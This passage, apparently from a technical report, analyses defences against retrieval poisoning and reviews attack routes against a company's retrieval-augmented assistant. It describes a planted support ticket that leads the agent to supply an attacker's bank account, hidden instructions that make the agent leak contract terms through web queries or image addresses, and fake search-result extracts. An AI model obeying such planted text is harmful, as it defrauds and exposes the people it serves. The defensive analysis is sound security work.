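Multiplying the defences' separate effects predicts their combined effect quite well here. On their own, hybrid search, re-ranking and isolation left 91%, 81% and 66% of the attack's original success. Multiplying these by the original success rate of 57.5% predicts 28% for all three together, close to the measured 25.6%. One would expect this of an attack that was not designed for any of the defences. The adapted attack regained some of the lost success, although each passage took 42 to 51 minutes to prepare instead of 15.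 Nobody has shown how well the full combination works against an attacker who also prepares for isolation.

Isolation was the strongest single defence but stopped fewer attacks than it should have. One planted passage has one vote in five, so it should lose whenever two others agree on the correct answer. The 38% attack success rate suggests that for many questions the other passages gave no usable answer or gave several different ones. Voting over ten passages with all three defences lowered the attack success rate to 21.3%, but answers took 11 times as long as with no defence, compared with six times as long when voting over five passages.

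### A security review of one company assistant

Each of these experiments follows a single route from the corpus to the answer, but a full system has several. For example, a company might have an assistant that answers employees' questions. It runs a hybrid search over internal documents, removes those the user isn't allowed to read, and sends the 50 best passages to a language-model re-ranker hosted by another company. An agent reads the top five of these. It can search up to five times, and it turns to the web when the internal results look poor. The chat window displays the answer with any images and links.

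A review can start with who is able to put text into each source.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Two editors in human resources | All employees |
| Project wiki | Any employee | All employees |
| Support tickets | Anyone who emails the support address | All employees |
| Supplier contracts | The legal team uploads them, but suppliers write much of the text | Legal and finance |
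| Web pages | Anyone with a website | Everyone |

The company's list of permissions would be misleading about two of these sources. Only the support software can create a ticket, and only the legal team can add a contract, but outsiders write the text in both.

| Component | Untrusted text it reads | What the text can change | Where data can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model and keyword index | Every internal document | Which 50 passages become candidates | Nowhere, if the company runs them itself |
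| Re-ranker | The 50 candidates | The order of all 50, and so which five the agent reads | To the re-ranker's host, which receives all 50 |
| Agent | The best five passages, web pages, and its own history | The next query, the decision to use the web, when to stop, and the answer | To the search provider, in web queries |
| Chat window | The agent's answer | Which images and links appear | To any server whose image the window loads |

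Suppose an outsider emails the support address to say that a supplier, Northgate Printing, has a new bank account, and the email becomes a support ticket. A few weeks later, an employee asks which account to use for Northgate's invoice. Hybrid search finds the ticket because it shares words with the question, and the re-ranker puts it first because it contains a direct answer. The supplier's contract lists the real account, but this employee isn't allowed to read contracts, so the permission check removes the only document that contradicts the ticket. The agent finds no conflict and doesn't search again. The employee pays the attacker even though every component worked as intended.

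A poisoning filter could expose the system to more planted text by triggering the web fallback. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, TrustRAG often deleted every harmless passage. In this assistant, an empty result would send the agent to the web, the source where attackers can most easily plant text.

If someone in finance asks about the invoice, the agent can read both the ticket and the contract. A hidden instruction in the ticket could then make the agent copy contract terms into a web query or, as in EchoLeak, into an image address.

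Adding separate routes into the system increases the risk, whereas adding stages along one route reduces it. If a planted ticket succeeds 12% of the time and a planted web page 15%, an attacker who tries both succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.88 × 0.85, or about 25%, assuming the two are independent. Another check on the ticket route would not lower the web page's 15% success rate.

The most reliable fixes remove a connection, because they don't depend on recognising an attack. The chat window can block images from outside addresses, and the system can switch off web search once the agent has read a restricted document. The company could host the re-ranker itself, or replace it with a cross-encoder that doesn't follow instructions. The false claim about the bank account is harder to stop, because it contains nothing suspicious. The assistant could answer payment questions only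 from contracts, and refer anyone who can't access those contracts to the finance team. This would reveal that a relevant contract exists, which does little harm here but might do more if the contract concerned a secret merger.

### How the review relates to published guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers much of the first table in its entry *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The entry lists poisoned data, leaks between groups that share a database, recovery of text from stored vectors, and sources that contradict each other. It recommends permission-aware databases, a review whenever an operator combines data from different sources, and retrieval logs that nobody can alter. These measures would help the company label its tickets and trace the false account afterwards. The advice to accept data only from trusted and verified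 sources is harder to follow, since it would rule out both the tickets and the web.

The entry doesn't cover re-rankers, web fallback or search loops, so an operator who used it as the only checklist would miss most of the second table. Other OWASP entries fill some of the gap, especially those on prompt injection and excessive agency (giving a system more freedom to act than it needs). OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, excessive agency now ranks third, and vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth. The security company Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the vector entry's scope has not changed, but that the entry on improper output handling now explicitly covers software that fetches content automatically, as the chat window does with images.

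MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues individual attack techniques in ATLAS. The outsider's email combines two of them: *RAG Poisoning*, which is placing text where the system will index it, and *Retrieval Content Crafting*, which is writing that text so that users' queries retrieve it. The attacker first has to learn that the assistant searches support tickets. MITRE calls this step *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*. Public documentation may mention that the assistant searches tickets, or its answers may reveal this by citing one.

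MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers the agent's tools. It concerns malicious content on the victim's system, so it applies more closely to a wiki page that the agent fetches than to a page on the public web. MITRE's *RAG Databases* covers a user who prompts the assistant to retrieve internal documents, such as an employee of this company collecting everything the wiki contains about a rival team.

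In MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection*, which the review could easily miss, the attacker writes part of a document to look like a separate search result. For example, part of a support ticket could look like an extract from the staff handbook. If the agent judges sources by labels in the prompt, it may trust the fake extract. There would also be no handbook page to delete, because the extract exists only inside the ticket. The company's software should therefore record each passage's source separately from the text and check that record before the agent relies on the passage for something like a payment.
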